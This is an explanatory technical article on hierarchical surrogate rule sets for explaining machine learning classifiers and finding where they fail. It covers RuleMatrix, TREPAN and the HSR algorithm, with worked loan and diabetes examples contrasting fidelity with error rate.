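# Hierarchical surrogate rule sets for exploring a machine learning model and finding where it fails

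## Surrogate rules, fidelity and failure regions

A surrogate rule set is a set of if-then rules that imitates a machine learning model too complex for a person to read. The model is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Analysts build surrogate rules to see how a model behaves across all its inputs. Interactive tools such as RuleMatrix, SuRE, RuleExplorer and Divisi display rules next to the model's mistakes.

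The practical reason for building surrogate rules is to find where the model makes mistakes. A developer normally tests a classifier on labelled cases that weren't used in training and reports a single figure, the share it gets right. If the figure is 90%, one case in ten is wrong, but the figure doesn't show which cases those are. The errors may be spread evenly, or they may be concentrated among self-employed applicants under 25.

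*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The paper measures the model's error by log loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the true class; a model that always guesses fifty-fifty scores 0.69. The log loss over about 30,000 people is 0.35, which looks acceptable, but it is 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men. It also rises with education, from 0.33 for people who stopped at high school to 0.44 for those with bachelor's degrees, 0.49 for those with master's degrees and 0.56 for those with doctorates. Only about 400 people have doctorates, so reducing their loss to the average would lower the overall loss by roughly 0.003.

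Someone had to think of splitting the data by education. Chung and colleagues point out that practitioners often do not know in advance which groups matter, and that there are too many possible groups to check them all. Rules fitted to the model seem to offer candidate groups. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) includes "When and where is the model likely to fail?" among four questions that its rules should help a doctor or a financial expert answer. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) lists finding the model's errors in subgroups among the things experts want from a global explanation. Whether surrogate rules can help find these errors depends on what the rules are trained on.

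### Training a surrogate

To build a surrogate, the analyst runs the trained model on a set of cases, often the ones it was trained on, and records its predictions. The analyst then trains a second, readable model to reproduce those predictions from the same features. Ming and colleagues describe the two models as teacher and student, with the teacher's predictions replacing the true labels. Because the procedure needs only the first model's inputs and outputs, it works on neural networks as well as random forests.

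Suppose the model predicts default for an applicant who repaid. In the surrogate's training data, this applicant is labeled a default, so a good surrogate will learn to predict default too.

The approach goes back to the 1990s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. TREPAN can generate new cases and use the network to label them, so it does not run short of examples in the lower branches as ordinary tree-growing programs do. It treats the network as a black box, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could also imitate other opaque models.

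Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general task in one line:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $h$ is the model and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a readable family $\mathcal{G}$, such as small trees. $L(g,h)$ measures how far their predictions differ, $R(g)$ measures how complicated the surrogate is, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for simplicity. The expression doesn't include the true label, so training doesn't reward a surrogate for separating the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

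Most surrogates match the model only approximately, on a finite set of cases, but Vidal and Ferry also describe methods that produce exact ones. One of these turns a random forest into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. Even this tree repeats all of the forest's mistakes without showing which predictions are wrong.

### Trees, lists, sets and hierarchies

A condition is one test on one feature, such as "age over 50". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and assigns a class. For example, if the applicant has an earlier default and a low income, the model predicts default. Analysts can arrange rules in several ways, and the arrangement affects how to read each one.

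A decision tree divides the cases by a single condition, then applies further conditions in each branch until it assigns a class. Each path from top to bottom reads as a rule. Every case follows exactly one path, so the rules neither overlap nor leave gaps. However, the tree is rigid because all the paths must start from the same condition. Yuan and colleagues argue that a tree must be deep and large to imitate a complex model accurately, which defeats the purpose of a readable surrogate.

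In a rule list, the first rule that matches determines the prediction. An example is "if income is high, predict repayment; otherwise, if there is an earlier default, predict default; otherwise, predict repayment." The rule about earlier defaults applies only to people without a high income, but its text does not mention income, so a reader who sees it outside the list will misread it.

The rules in a rule set have no order. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec define a rule set in *Interpretable Decision Sets* as a set of independent if-then rules, so a reader can take each rule by itself. However, the rules can overlap. An applicant with a high income and an earlier default may satisfy two rules that predict different classes, and *No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining supposedly readable models, observes that the set is then not a classification function. This matters less when the rules only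 describe a model, because the model has already made its prediction and the analyst can see which of the two rules doesn't match it. A rule set can also leave some cases uncovered.

A rule hierarchy gives readers an order in which to read the rules. One kind groups rules by their shared opening conditions. For example, "earlier default and low income" and "earlier default and short employment" both go under "earlier default", while a rule that opens with "low savings" starts its own branch. Yuan and colleagues want this structure because a flat set makes it hard to see whether all rules with a common condition lead to the same class, or whether one small extra condition reverses the prediction. Another kind orders rules by level of detail, with broad rules at the top and narrower ones beneath. The rules in a hierarchy can come from many different trees and can overlap, even though the hierarchy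 may look like a single decision tree on screen.

Each branch is also a subgroup, which is useful for finding errors. The branch "Earlier default", for example, picks out a set of applicants, and the analyst can count how often the model is wrong about them.

### Coverage, fidelity and error rate

Let $D$ be the data set, $F(x)$ the model's prediction for a case with features $x$, and $y$ the true label of that case. A rule $r$ predicts the class $c_r$, and $D_r$ is the set of cases that satisfy the rule's conditions. Vertical bars around a set denote the number of cases in it.

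$$\text{coverage}(r) = \frac{|D_r|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{fidelity}(r) = \frac{|\{x \in D_r : F(x) = c_r\}|}{|D_r|}$$

$$\text{error rate}(S) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : F(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

The coverage of a whole rule set is the share of the data that at least one rule describes. Fidelity can also refer to a whole surrogate. Ming and colleagues calculate it as the share of all cases on which their rule list and the model give the same class. A trivial surrogate can have high overall fidelity. If a model predicts repayment for 95% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts repayment has a fidelity of 95% but disagrees with the model on every predicted default. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, mentions calculating fidelity separately for each class as a remedy for unbalanced data.

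Only the error rate depends on the true label $y$, so anyone with access to the model can measure coverage and fidelity on as many unlabelled cases as they like. The error rate is best measured on held-out data, meaning labelled cases used neither to train the model nor to find the rules. Models tend to do better on the cases they were trained on, and rules chosen for their high error rate on one sample tend to have a lower error rate on a new one.

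A failure region is a subgroup on which the model's error rate is well above its overall error rate. Definitions differ slightly in what they compare the subgroup with. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares medical images that have a given attribute with images of the same class that lack it. Chung and colleagues compare a subgroup with all the remaining data. The choice matters when the subgroup is large. For example, if the model errs on 40% of one half of the data and 10% of the other, the first half's error rate is 15 points above the overall rate of 25% and 30 points above the rate for the rest.

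Chung and colleagues set two conditions for "well above". A statistical test must indicate that the higher loss is unlikely to be chance, and the effect size must exceed a threshold that the user sets. The effect size is the gap in average loss relative to the spread of losses among individual cases. People with doctorates in the census example have an effect size of 0.33, between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) on the usual scale.

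An analyst who uses a rule set to check many subgroups can easily mistake chance variation for a model failure. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests on ordinary subgroups have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and thirty tests have a 79% chance.

### One loan rule, two disagreements

Readers of surrogate rules easily confuse low fidelity, which means the rule's predictions often differ from the model's, with a high error rate, which means the model's predictions are often wrong.

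A rule "predicts repayment" and covers 200 loan applicants. The model also predicts repayment for 180 of them, so the fidelity is 90%. Checked against what the applicants actually did, the model is wrong about 50, so its error rate in this subgroup is 25%. Neither number fixes where the 50 errors lie. They may include all of the 20 applicants on whom rule and model disagree, or some, or none:

| Model errors among the 20 disagreements | Model's error rate on those 20 | Model's error rate on the other 180 | Error rate of the rule itself |
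|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 17% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 28% | 35% |

If all 20 disagreements are errors, the model is wrong every time the rule misdescribes it and does fairly well elsewhere. The model predicted that these 20 people would default, but they repaid, so a lender that followed the model would have turned away good customers. The other 30 errors are loans that went bad. The rule would then predict outcomes better than the model, with 15% errors against 25%. If none of the disagreements is an error, all 50 errors are bad loans, and all occur where the rule matches the model's prediction.

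The rule's wording, coverage and fidelity are the same in every row of the table, as is the model's error rate of 25%. We can find the 20 disagreements by comparing the rule's predictions with the model's, but we need true labels to tell whether they are mistakes.

Whether a 25% error rate makes the subgroup a failure region depends on the model's overall error rate. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on a real loan data set, and it reached an accuracy of 73.6%, or an error rate of 26.4%. The subgroup would be slightly better than average for that model. For a model with an overall error rate of 10%, it would be an obvious failure region.

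TREPAN's published results allow a similar calculation on real data. One task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Craven and Shavlik report that the network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the tree on 87.6%, while the two agreed on 85.7%. The tree therefore matched the correct answer more often than it matched the network. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so these averages imply that the network erred on about 40% of the disagreements and about 4% of the agreements. Disagreement was a fairly good warning sign, since about 60% of the network's errors were on cases where the two disagreed.

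On a second task, with congressional voting records, the same arithmetic gives the network an error rate of about 33% where the tree disagreed with it and 7% where the tree agreed. But they agreed on 95.9% of cases, so an analyst who checked only the disagreements would have missed about five in six of the network's errors. Both data sets are small (468 and 435 examples), and the 33% rests on roughly six errors, so the contrast between the two rates is more reliable than their exact values.

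Fidelity can also mislead a search for failure regions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network on California housing data, using only the middle 80% of homes by income, and fitted a linear formula to imitate it. Fidelity here is the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula reproduces. It was about 0.65 on both the middle group and the top tenth by income, but the network's typical error was 0.519 on the middle group and 0.927 on the top tenth. On the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289, although the network's error was 0.548, only slightly higher than on the middle group. A search for low fidelity would therefore have flagged the low-income homes and missed the high-income ones.

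This is a single small preprint on regression with a linear surrogate, and rules for a classifier might do better. Each rule at least picks out a group that an analyst can name and check, and a model's errors may cluster in the same groups as its predictions. But training a surrogate doesn't make them do so, and only labelled cases can show whether rules fitted to a model's predictions also identify where those predictions are wrong.

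## RuleMatrix: tracing a diabetes model's errors from a flat list of rules

RuleMatrix displays a surrogate rule list as a table, with one rule per row and the model's mistakes marked beside each rule. The rules are ordered but not arranged in a hierarchy. Ming and colleagues built the tool for people such as doctors and bank analysts, who have to work with a classifier but know little about machine learning. They also used it themselves to look for errors in a diabetes model, which is a good first test of whether surrogate rules can help someone find a failure region.

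### From the model to a list of rules

RuleMatrix extracts its list in four steps. It first estimates how the features are distributed in the training data. If $x_d$ stands for the features with separate categories and $x_c$ for the numeric ones, the estimate has two factors:

$$f(x) = \Pr(x_d)\, f(x_c \mid x_d)$$

The first factor is the share of training cases with a given combination of categories, such as "self-employed, renting". The second is the average of a set of bell curves, one centered on the numeric values of each training case with that combination.

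Next, the program draws new cases from this estimate, in effect picking a real case at random and shifting each numeric value by a random amount. With 576 training cases and eight numeric features, as in the diabetes example below, the formula for the width of the curves gives a fairly large typical shift of about 0.55 standard deviations per feature.

The model then labels the new cases, as in TREPAN. But nobody knows whether an artificial patient would have developed diabetes, so these cases can't be used to find the model's errors.

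In the last step, the program fits a rule list to the artificial cases and the model's labels. It cuts the numeric features into intervals, collects combinations of conditions that occur often, and passes them to the algorithm from *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2017). This algorithm searches for a list that works well as a whole, whereas decision-tree programs usually choose one split at a time. The analyst can set a preference for short lists and short rules in advance.

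The tool's code package, RuleMatrix's *rule-matrix-py*, includes a small example in which a neural network sorts irises into three species. With rounded numbers, the list is:

- If the petal is shorter than 3.0 cm, predict setosa (94% probability).
- Otherwise, if the petal is wider than 2.1 cm, predict virginica (96%).
- Otherwise, if the petal is shorter than 4.7 cm, predict versicolor (95%).
- Otherwise, predict virginica (80%).

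The final rule has no conditions. It covers irises with petals longer than 4.7 cm and no wider than 2.1 cm, but the reader has to work that out from the three rules above it. It also has the lowest probability of the four, so the list leaves its least clear-cut group without a description. In a list of 20 or more rules, working out which cases the last rule covers takes real effort.

### Rows, columns and striped boxes

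In the RuleMatrix display, each row is a rule and each column is a feature. If a rule has a condition on a feature, the cell contains a small histogram of that feature with a grey box over the range the rule allows. A reader can scan the "age" column to see which rules use age and what ranges they allow. This is difficult in a text list, where the same feature may come first in one rule and third in the next. On the left, a vertical band represents all the cases. It branches at each rule, and the width of the branch is proportional to the number of cases the rule catches.

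The support view, a panel on the right, shows each rule's fidelity as a number from 0 to 100, coloured green above 80, yellow from 50 to 80 and red below 50. It also shows the cases under each rule as a row of boxes. A box's colour gives the class the model predicted, its width gives the number of cases, and stripes mark wrong predictions. Users can switch between training and test cases.

The support view therefore shows the two disagreements in the loan example separately, and a rule can have both a green fidelity score and a long striped box.

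To shorten long lists, RuleMatrix lets users collapse rules that cover few cases or have low confidence, meaning that neither class clearly dominates among the model's predictions. Users looking for errors should probably reopen the collapsed rows, because the confidence filter hides groups with mixed predictions, which are a natural place for mistakes.

### What fidelity costs in length

Ming and colleagues measured fidelity on seven public data sets, using neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers and a support vector machine, which is also hard to interpret. Average fidelity over ten runs ranged from 86.8%, for a network with four hidden layers that classifies abalones by age, to 97.9%, for one with two hidden layers on the iris data. On the diabetes data, it was between 89.5% and 91.8%.

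More complicated networks are sometimes harder to imitate. On a bank's marketing data, fidelity was 96.4% for networks with one hidden layer, 92.1% for two and 89.1% for four. On the diabetes data, the number of layers made almost no difference.

Ming and colleagues varied the number of artificial cases from a quarter of the training set's size to eight times its size, on three data sets. With more artificial cases, fidelity generally rose, but the length of the rule lists rose steeply. They suggest starting with as many artificial cases as real ones and adding more until fidelity is good or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules. For some models, acceptable fidelity would take hundreds of rules.

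RuleMatrix can display more than 100 rules, but Ming and colleagues only checked that people could read lists with fewer than 60 rules and fewer than 20 features. A later tool, *RuleExplorer* (2024), keeps the matrix and adds an indented tree of rules.

### Searching for the diabetes model's errors

The *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990) of the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases covers 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or older, from near Phoenix, Arizona. It has eight numeric features: number of pregnancies, blood glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), age and a score for family history of diabetes. The label is "diabetes" for 268 of the women. According to Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, the label records a diagnosis within five years, so a model trained on these data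 forecasts whether a woman will be diagnosed in that time.

Ming and colleagues trained a neural network with two layers of 20 neurons on data from 576 women and tested it on 192 others. Its test accuracy averaged 72.4% over ten trainings. This is a weak model, because always predicting "healthy" would be right for 134 of the 192 test patients, or 69.8%.

RuleMatrix extracted 22 rules with a fidelity of 91%. The analysts loaded the training patients into the display and read down the list. The first rule predicts diabetes for anyone with glucose above 176. Rules 2 to 5 predict "healthy" with a probability above 98%, and the analysts concluded from them that women under 32 with a BMI below 36.5 are unlikely to have diabetes.

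They were most interested in women with diabetes whom the network had classified as healthy, because such a mistake can delay treatment. They used what they had learned from the rules to remove patients with clear predictions, keeping only women over 32 with glucose between 108 and 137. The network was 62% accurate on these 74 patients. They then removed women with a BMI below 27, who rarely have diabetes, and women with a family score above 1.18, who very often do. The network was 56% accurate on the remaining 62 patients, a large share of whom had diabetes that it had missed.

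The analysts then oversampled the group of 62 to try to improve the network, repeating some of its members to add 31 training cases. They trained ten new networks, and average test accuracy rose to 75.5%.

| Figure | Value | Patients it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the 22 rules | 91% | training set, as loaded in the display |
| Network's accuracy | 79% | 576 in the training set |
| Accuracy after the age and glucose filters | 62% | 74 in the training set |
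| Accuracy after the BMI and family filters | 56% | 62 in the training set |
| Mean accuracy of the original networks | 72.4% | 192 in the test set |
| Mean accuracy after oversampling | 75.5% | 192 in the test set |

### Did the rules find a failure region?

The analysts used four filters to assemble the group of 62 patients, which no single rule describes. The rules helped mainly by elimination, since they described the patients whose predictions were clear, and the analysts then looked at the true labels of those who were left. An analyst might have found a similar group by listing the patients to whom the network gave a probability near 50%, but Ming and colleagues don't make that comparison. The rules do add a description in terms of age, glucose and weight, which a doctor can understand and question.

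Accuracy also had to fall. The analysts removed patients with low or high glucose because the network classified most of them correctly, and removing correct predictions lowers the accuracy on the rest. In the last step, the BMI and family filters reduced the group from 74 patients to 62, and accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. Correct predictions therefore dropped from 46 to 35, which means the network had been right about 11 of the 12 patients removed.

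The fall is still meaningful, because the 62 patients make up 11% of the training set but account for 27 errors, about 22% of the network's training errors. The network's error rate is 44% in the group and about 18% outside it. The group looks like a failure region by the definition used here, although nearly four in five of the errors are outside it.

The 56% accuracy comes from 35 correct predictions out of 62, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 68%. The overall accuracy of 79% is well above that range. But the interval assumes that the analysts defined the group before seeing the results. They chose its limits while looking at the same patients' errors, which raises the risk of a chance finding.

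Applying the four filters to the test patients, which the display allows, would have been the remedy. Ming and colleagues report no such check, and it might not have been conclusive. If the group is equally common in the test set, it contains about 21 women there. An accuracy of 56% on 21 patients has a confidence interval from about 36% to 75%, which would include the network's overall test accuracy.

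The case study doesn't show whether these errors come from a flaw in the network or from features that can't separate the women in this group. The women have middling glucose and no strong family history, and the network has to forecast a diagnosis up to five years ahead. Some of them will develop diabetes and others with nearly the same measurements won't. Ming and colleagues conclude that patients without obvious indicators are difficult to classify. If the eight features can't separate these women, another model would fail on them too, and a doctor should order more tests instead of retraining the network.

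The improvement after oversampling is only weak evidence on this question. A rise from 72.4% to 75.5% is about six more correct predictions among 192 patients. The accuracies of the ten new networks had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or four patients. If the original networks varied about as much, a 3.1-point gap between the averages is more than the randomness of training would normally produce. However, all the networks were tested on the same 192 women, so the ten runs don't show that the gain would appear with other patients.

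Ming and colleagues also compare the best network before oversampling (74.0%) with the best one after it (78.6%) and call the difference significant, but they report no statistical test. Choosing the best of several networks by its test score inflates both scores.

I would have liked to see a simple control run that repeated 31 randomly chosen patients, and the new networks' accuracy on the difficult group itself. Without these results, we don't know whether the gain came from the region the analysts found.

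Other results on the same data suggest that the first network could easily have been improved. Sirocchi and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers and no oversampling, which averaged about 76.5% over 100 different splits. *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus* (Smith, Everhart and colleagues, 1988) tested an early neural network on this population three decades before RuleMatrix. According to notes from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, that network was 76% accurate for both sick and healthy women, after training on 576 cases and testing on 192. The splits differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a network can evidently reach 75.5% without help from the rules.

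Missing measurements affect the rules as well. The institute's notes list no missing values, but many measurements are zero where zero is impossible. Sirocchi and colleagues treat these zeros as missing values, which make up 48.7% of the insulin data and 29.6% of the skin-thickness data. Ming and colleagues don't mention replacing the zeros. If they left them in, a rule such as "insulin below 100" would cover both women with low insulin and women whose insulin wasn't measured. The zeros should have little effect on the four filters, because only 0.65% of glucose values and 1.43% of BMI values are missing, and Sirocchi and colleagues list no gaps for age or the family score.

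### Nine people read the display

Ming and colleagues also asked nine people aged 22 to 30 to use RuleMatrix. Six were graduate students in computer science, and three had worked on research projects related to machine learning. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, each answered 12 questions about a network trained on the diabetes data and its list of 20 rules. They took just under 15 minutes on average.

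In one task, the experimenters highlighted four rules and asked participants under which one the model was most likely to be wrong. Participants got 17 of 18 answers right, where guessing would give four or five. They also got 17 of 18 right when asked which highlighted rule represented the model most reliably, so they could evidently distinguish the fidelity score from the striped boxes. They did worst at matching a rule to its description in words, with 16 of 18 right, where people confused "29 < x" with "x < 29".

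These scores measure whether people can read the display. To answer the error question, participants only had to find the rule with the most stripes, and they chose from four options. They did not have to combine age, glucose and BMI into a new group, as the analysts did in the diabetes case, or decide whether a group was too small to trust. The study also had no comparison group using a plain text list or a table of errors. This is reasonable for a usability test, but it doesn't establish whether a doctor could find a failure region with RuleMatrix. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully validated the method with experts in fields such as health care.

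### From a list to a tree

A year later, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) moved from a list to a hierarchy in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, describing their tool as a follow-up to RuleMatrix. The tool fits a decision tree to the model's predictions and displays the tree beside a table of its rules, so a reader can start with a broad group and open the branches of interest. Collapsing a branch makes the surrogate smaller and usually less faithful to the model, and two bars show the change. On credit-risk data, trees with 101 to 113 nodes matched three models on 94% to 95% of cases, while a perfect match required 271 to 353 nodes.

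Di Castro and Bertini also dropped RuleMatrix's question about when and where the model is likely to fail, and asked instead which of the model's behaviours the surrogate can't simulate. Their table gives each rule's fidelity and the number of cases in each class, but has no counterpart to RuleMatrix's striped boxes. An analyst could use the new tool to find the branches where the tree misdescribes the diabetes network, but would need another tool to find the women whom the network had misclassified.

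## How hierarchical surrogate rules are built

Hierarchical Surrogate Rules (HSR) is an algorithm that collects short rules from many decision trees and arranges them in one hierarchy. Yuan and colleagues presented it in their 2022 preprint together with SuRE, the interface that displays the rules. Bertini worked on both HSR and the 2019 surrogate tree, and most of HSR's steps can be understood as ways to address the weaknesses of that single tree.

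### The limits of a single tree

Di Castro and Bertini name two drawbacks of their surrogate tree. The number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, and the same feature can appear at several levels, which makes it hard to see how the model uses that feature overall.

The measured tree sizes give an idea of how much a reader would have to take in. A binary tree has one more endpoint than it has splits, and each endpoint is a rule, so the approximate credit-risk trees contain 51 to 57 rules and the exact ones 136 to 177. Maximum fidelity took an average of 13 nodes across the models tested on the iris data, but 319 on a demographic data set.

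Five people with long experience in machine learning tried the tool. All five read the rules correctly in the training phase, and two of them then spent almost an hour on the credit-risk tree. Di Castro and Bertini report that the two drew many conclusions about how features relate to the predictions, but do not say whether the conclusions were right.

For finding errors, the shared first condition is a bigger problem than the length. Suppose a loan model does badly on self-employed applicants at every income level, and the surrogate tree splits first on income. That split divides the self-employed between two branches, and later splits divide them further, so the analyst sees several small groups with somewhat raised error rates instead of one group that is easy to describe. A tree that split first on employment type would have kept them together, but nobody knows beforehand which first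 split to ask for, so HSR grows many trees with different first splits.

### Bins and a forest

HSR first cuts each numeric feature into bins by percentile. The default is three bins, so "age" becomes low, middle or high, with about a third of the cases in each. This keeps the conditions simple and makes them easier to compare, because every rule that uses age takes its cut points from the same small set.

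Binning also reduces the number of possible rules. With three bins, a condition can restrict a feature to five ranges: low, middle, high, low-to-middle or middle-to-high. If the data has eight numeric features and a rule uses at most three, there are 7,740 possible combinations of conditions. With ten bins, there are 54 ranges per feature and about 8.9 million combinations.

However, wide bins can hide a failure region. Suppose a model is wrong about 40% of the youngest tenth of applicants and 10% of everyone else, for an overall error rate of 13%. With three bins, the youngest tenth shares the "low" bin with people up to the 33rd percentile, and the error rate in that bin is only 19%. With ten bins, the youngest tenth has its own bin, which shows the 40% error rate. An analyst who suspects failures at the extreme values of a feature should try more bins, although this creates many more groups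 to check.

HSR next trains a random forest of 100 trees on the model's predictions. Each tree is normally trained on a random sample of the cases and chooses each split from a random selection of the features, so the trees start with different conditions. This forest is part of the surrogate and separate from the model under study, which may be a neural network or another forest. HSR uses the forest as a source of possible rules and doesn't use the trees' combined vote.

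The training target limits which rules the forest produces, because splitting on a feature unrelated to the model's predictions doesn't help a tree reproduce them. If the loan model ignores type of employment, and self-employed applicants resemble the others in income and savings, then its predictions are the same for both groups. The self-employed may still default twice as often, which would make them a failure region, but separating them would not improve the trees' fit. Some trees may split on employment by chance, when the random selection of features includes nothing better, but this is not a reliable way to find what the model has overlooked.

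### Walking down each tree

The user sets a minimum coverage, a minimum fidelity and a maximum number of conditions. HSR follows every branch down from the top of each tree. When it reaches a node that meets all three limits, it keeps the path to that node as a candidate rule and ignores the nodes below it.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that 300 of 1,000 loan applicants will default. The limits are a minimum coverage of 5% (50 applicants), a minimum fidelity of 85% and a maximum of three conditions per rule. Each node's rule predicts the class that the model predicts more often for the applicants in that node.

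| Node | Applicants | Predicted to default | Fidelity | What HSR does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier default | 200 | 150 | 75% | Continues |
| Earlier default, low income | 120 | 110 | 92% | Keeps the rule "default" |
| Earlier default, higher income | 80 | 40 | 50% | Continues, but the next split leaves 45 and 35 applicants, both too few |
| No earlier default | 800 | 150 | 81% | Continues |
| No earlier default, high income | 300 | 15 | 95% | Keeps the rule "repayment" |
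| No earlier default, lower income | 500 | 135 | 73% | Continues |
| No earlier default, lower income, high savings | 300 | 25 | 92% | Keeps the rule "repayment" |
| No earlier default, lower income, low savings | 200 | 110 | 55% | Gives up, having used three conditions |

This tree produces three candidate rules, which cover 720 applicants. It produces no rule for the other 280, for whom the model's predictions are split almost evenly between default (150) and repayment (130). Other trees may cover some of these applicants by grouping them differently.

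Stopping at the first suitable node keeps rules short, but it can hide errors inside a broad rule. Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants with a high income and no earlier default are self-employed. The model predicts repayment for all 60, but 30 of them default. It is wrong about 12 of the other 240. The error rate is 50% among the self-employed and 14% for the rule as a whole. That 14% would look unremarkable for a model with an overall error rate of 12%.

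The narrower group would have met every limit, with a coverage of 6%, a fidelity of 100% and three conditions. HSR never evaluates it in this tree because the walk ended one level higher. Another tree might reach the same people by splitting on employment first, if the self-employed as a whole receive mixed predictions and the walk has to continue.

The minimum fidelity also determines what kind of failure region a candidate rule can be. Where the model agrees with a rule, the model is wrong exactly when the rule is wrong. The two error rates can therefore differ only through the cases on which they disagree:

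$$\left|\;\text{error rate}(D_r) - \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_r : y \neq c_r\}|}{|D_r|}\;\right| \;\le\; 1 - \text{fidelity}(r)$$

The fraction is the rule's own error rate. With a minimum fidelity of 85%, the model's error rate on the cases a rule covers is within 15 percentage points of the rule's. In the earlier loan example, where fidelity was 90%, the two error rates were never more than 10 points apart.

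When a rule is highly faithful, the model gives nearly everyone in its group the same prediction. The rule marks a failure region if the true outcomes in that group are mixed or mostly of the other class, as with the self-employed applicants. Groups in which the model's predictions are mixed can't pass the fidelity limit, however many of those predictions are wrong.

### Choosing a small set of rules

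A hundred trees produce far too many candidates to read, and many of them describe nearly the same cases. HSR reduces them with greedy set cover, a standard procedure that repeatedly picks the rule that adds the most cases not yet described. Let $C$ be the set of candidates and $U$ the cases that the selected rules already cover. The next pick is

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in C} |D_r \setminus U|$$

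HSR stops when the best remaining rule would add less than 0.5% of the cases that the candidate rules can cover together. If they can cover 10,000 cases, a rule has to add at least 50. Selecting more rules never increases the number of new cases that a remaining rule would add, so once the best one falls below the threshold, no later rule could meet it. The threshold also limits HSR to 200 rules.

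Greedy selection doesn't always find the smallest possible set of rules, but a standard mathematical result guarantees that its first 20 rules, for example, cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible 20.

An invented example with ten loan applicants and four candidate rules shows how set cover can affect a failure region. Rules r1, r2 and r3 predict repayment, r4 predicts default, and the model agrees with each rule on all the applicants that rule covers.

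| Rule | Applicants covered | New in round 1 | New in round 2 | New in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | **5** | – | – |
| r2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | **3** | – |
| r3 | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| r4 | 9, 10 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

HSR picks r1, then r2, then r4. Every applicant now has a rule, and r3 adds nothing, so HSR drops it.

Now suppose that applicants 1, 2, 6 and 7 default. The model predicted repayment for them and is wrong about exactly these four, which gives it an overall error rate of 40%. The analyst sees three rules with these error rates:

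- r1: two errors among five applicants, or 40%
- r2: two errors among four applicants, or 50%
- r4: no errors among two applicants, or 0%

None of the remaining rules has an error rate much higher than the overall rate. The dropped rule, r3, had an error rate of 100% and covered every error the model made. The analyst can't recover r3 by combining the remaining rules, because r1 and r2 share only applicant 5, whom the model classifies correctly.

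This would happen even without the greedy shortcut. Only r1 covers applicants 3 and 4, only r2 covers applicant 8, and only r4 covers applicants 9 and 10, so any method that describes all ten applicants with as few rules as possible must choose the same three. Set cover counts applicants without using their true labels, so whether the failure region survives in this example depends on luck. If the model had been wrong about applicants 9 and 10 instead, HSR would have selected the same rules, and r4 would have shown an error rate of 100%.

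In real data, HSR is more likely to pick broad rules than narrow ones. If a broader candidate covers all the cases of a narrower rule, the narrower rule can never add more cases, so HSR could pick it first only in a tie. Once HSR has picked the broader rule, the narrower one adds nothing. Even if another tree found a rule for the 60 self-employed applicants, HSR would leave it out of the final set because the rule for all 300 applicants with a high income and no earlier default already covers them.

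In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) raise a related objection to simplified rule sets in general, arguing that simplification often removes statistically weak rules that a domain expert would have valued. The ten-applicant example is in one way worse, because r3 isn't weak. It covers 40% of the data with perfect fidelity and is removed only because other rules already cover the same people.

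An analyst could save the full list of candidates and calculate an error rate for each before set cover removes any. That would have exposed r3, but it would also mean checking hundreds or thousands of overlapping groups and confirming the worst ones on fresh labelled cases.

### Joining the rules into a hierarchy

The last step joins rules that begin with the same conditions. Four illustrative rules are enough to show how this works:

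- If earlier default and low income, predict default.
- If earlier default and short employment, predict default.
- If low income and short employment, predict default.
- If low income and high savings, predict repayment.

The first two rules go under "earlier default" and the last two under "low income". A reader can then see at once that the first two lead to the same prediction and the last two to opposite ones.

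But low income also appears in the first rule, which is in the other branch. The order of the conditions makes no difference to which applicants satisfy a rule, because "earlier default and low income" describes the same people as "low income and earlier default". It does change the hierarchy. If income comes before earlier default in every rule, the "low income" branch has three rules and the "earlier default" branch has one:

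| Top of the branch | Next condition, with earlier default first | Next condition, with income first |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier default | Low income; short employment | Short employment |
| Low income | Short employment; high savings | Earlier default; short employment; high savings |

A reader of the second version could easily conclude that earlier defaults matter little to the model, although the four rules are the same.

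The order of the conditions also determines which broader groups the analyst sees. A rule with conditions A, B and C contains six smaller combinations (each condition alone and each pair), but a branch that runs from A to B to C shows only "A" and "A and B". If the model's errors are concentrated among cases that satisfy B and C, this branch has no node for that group. Other rules may supply one. The analyst can also create one by reordering the conditions, but has to think of doing so.

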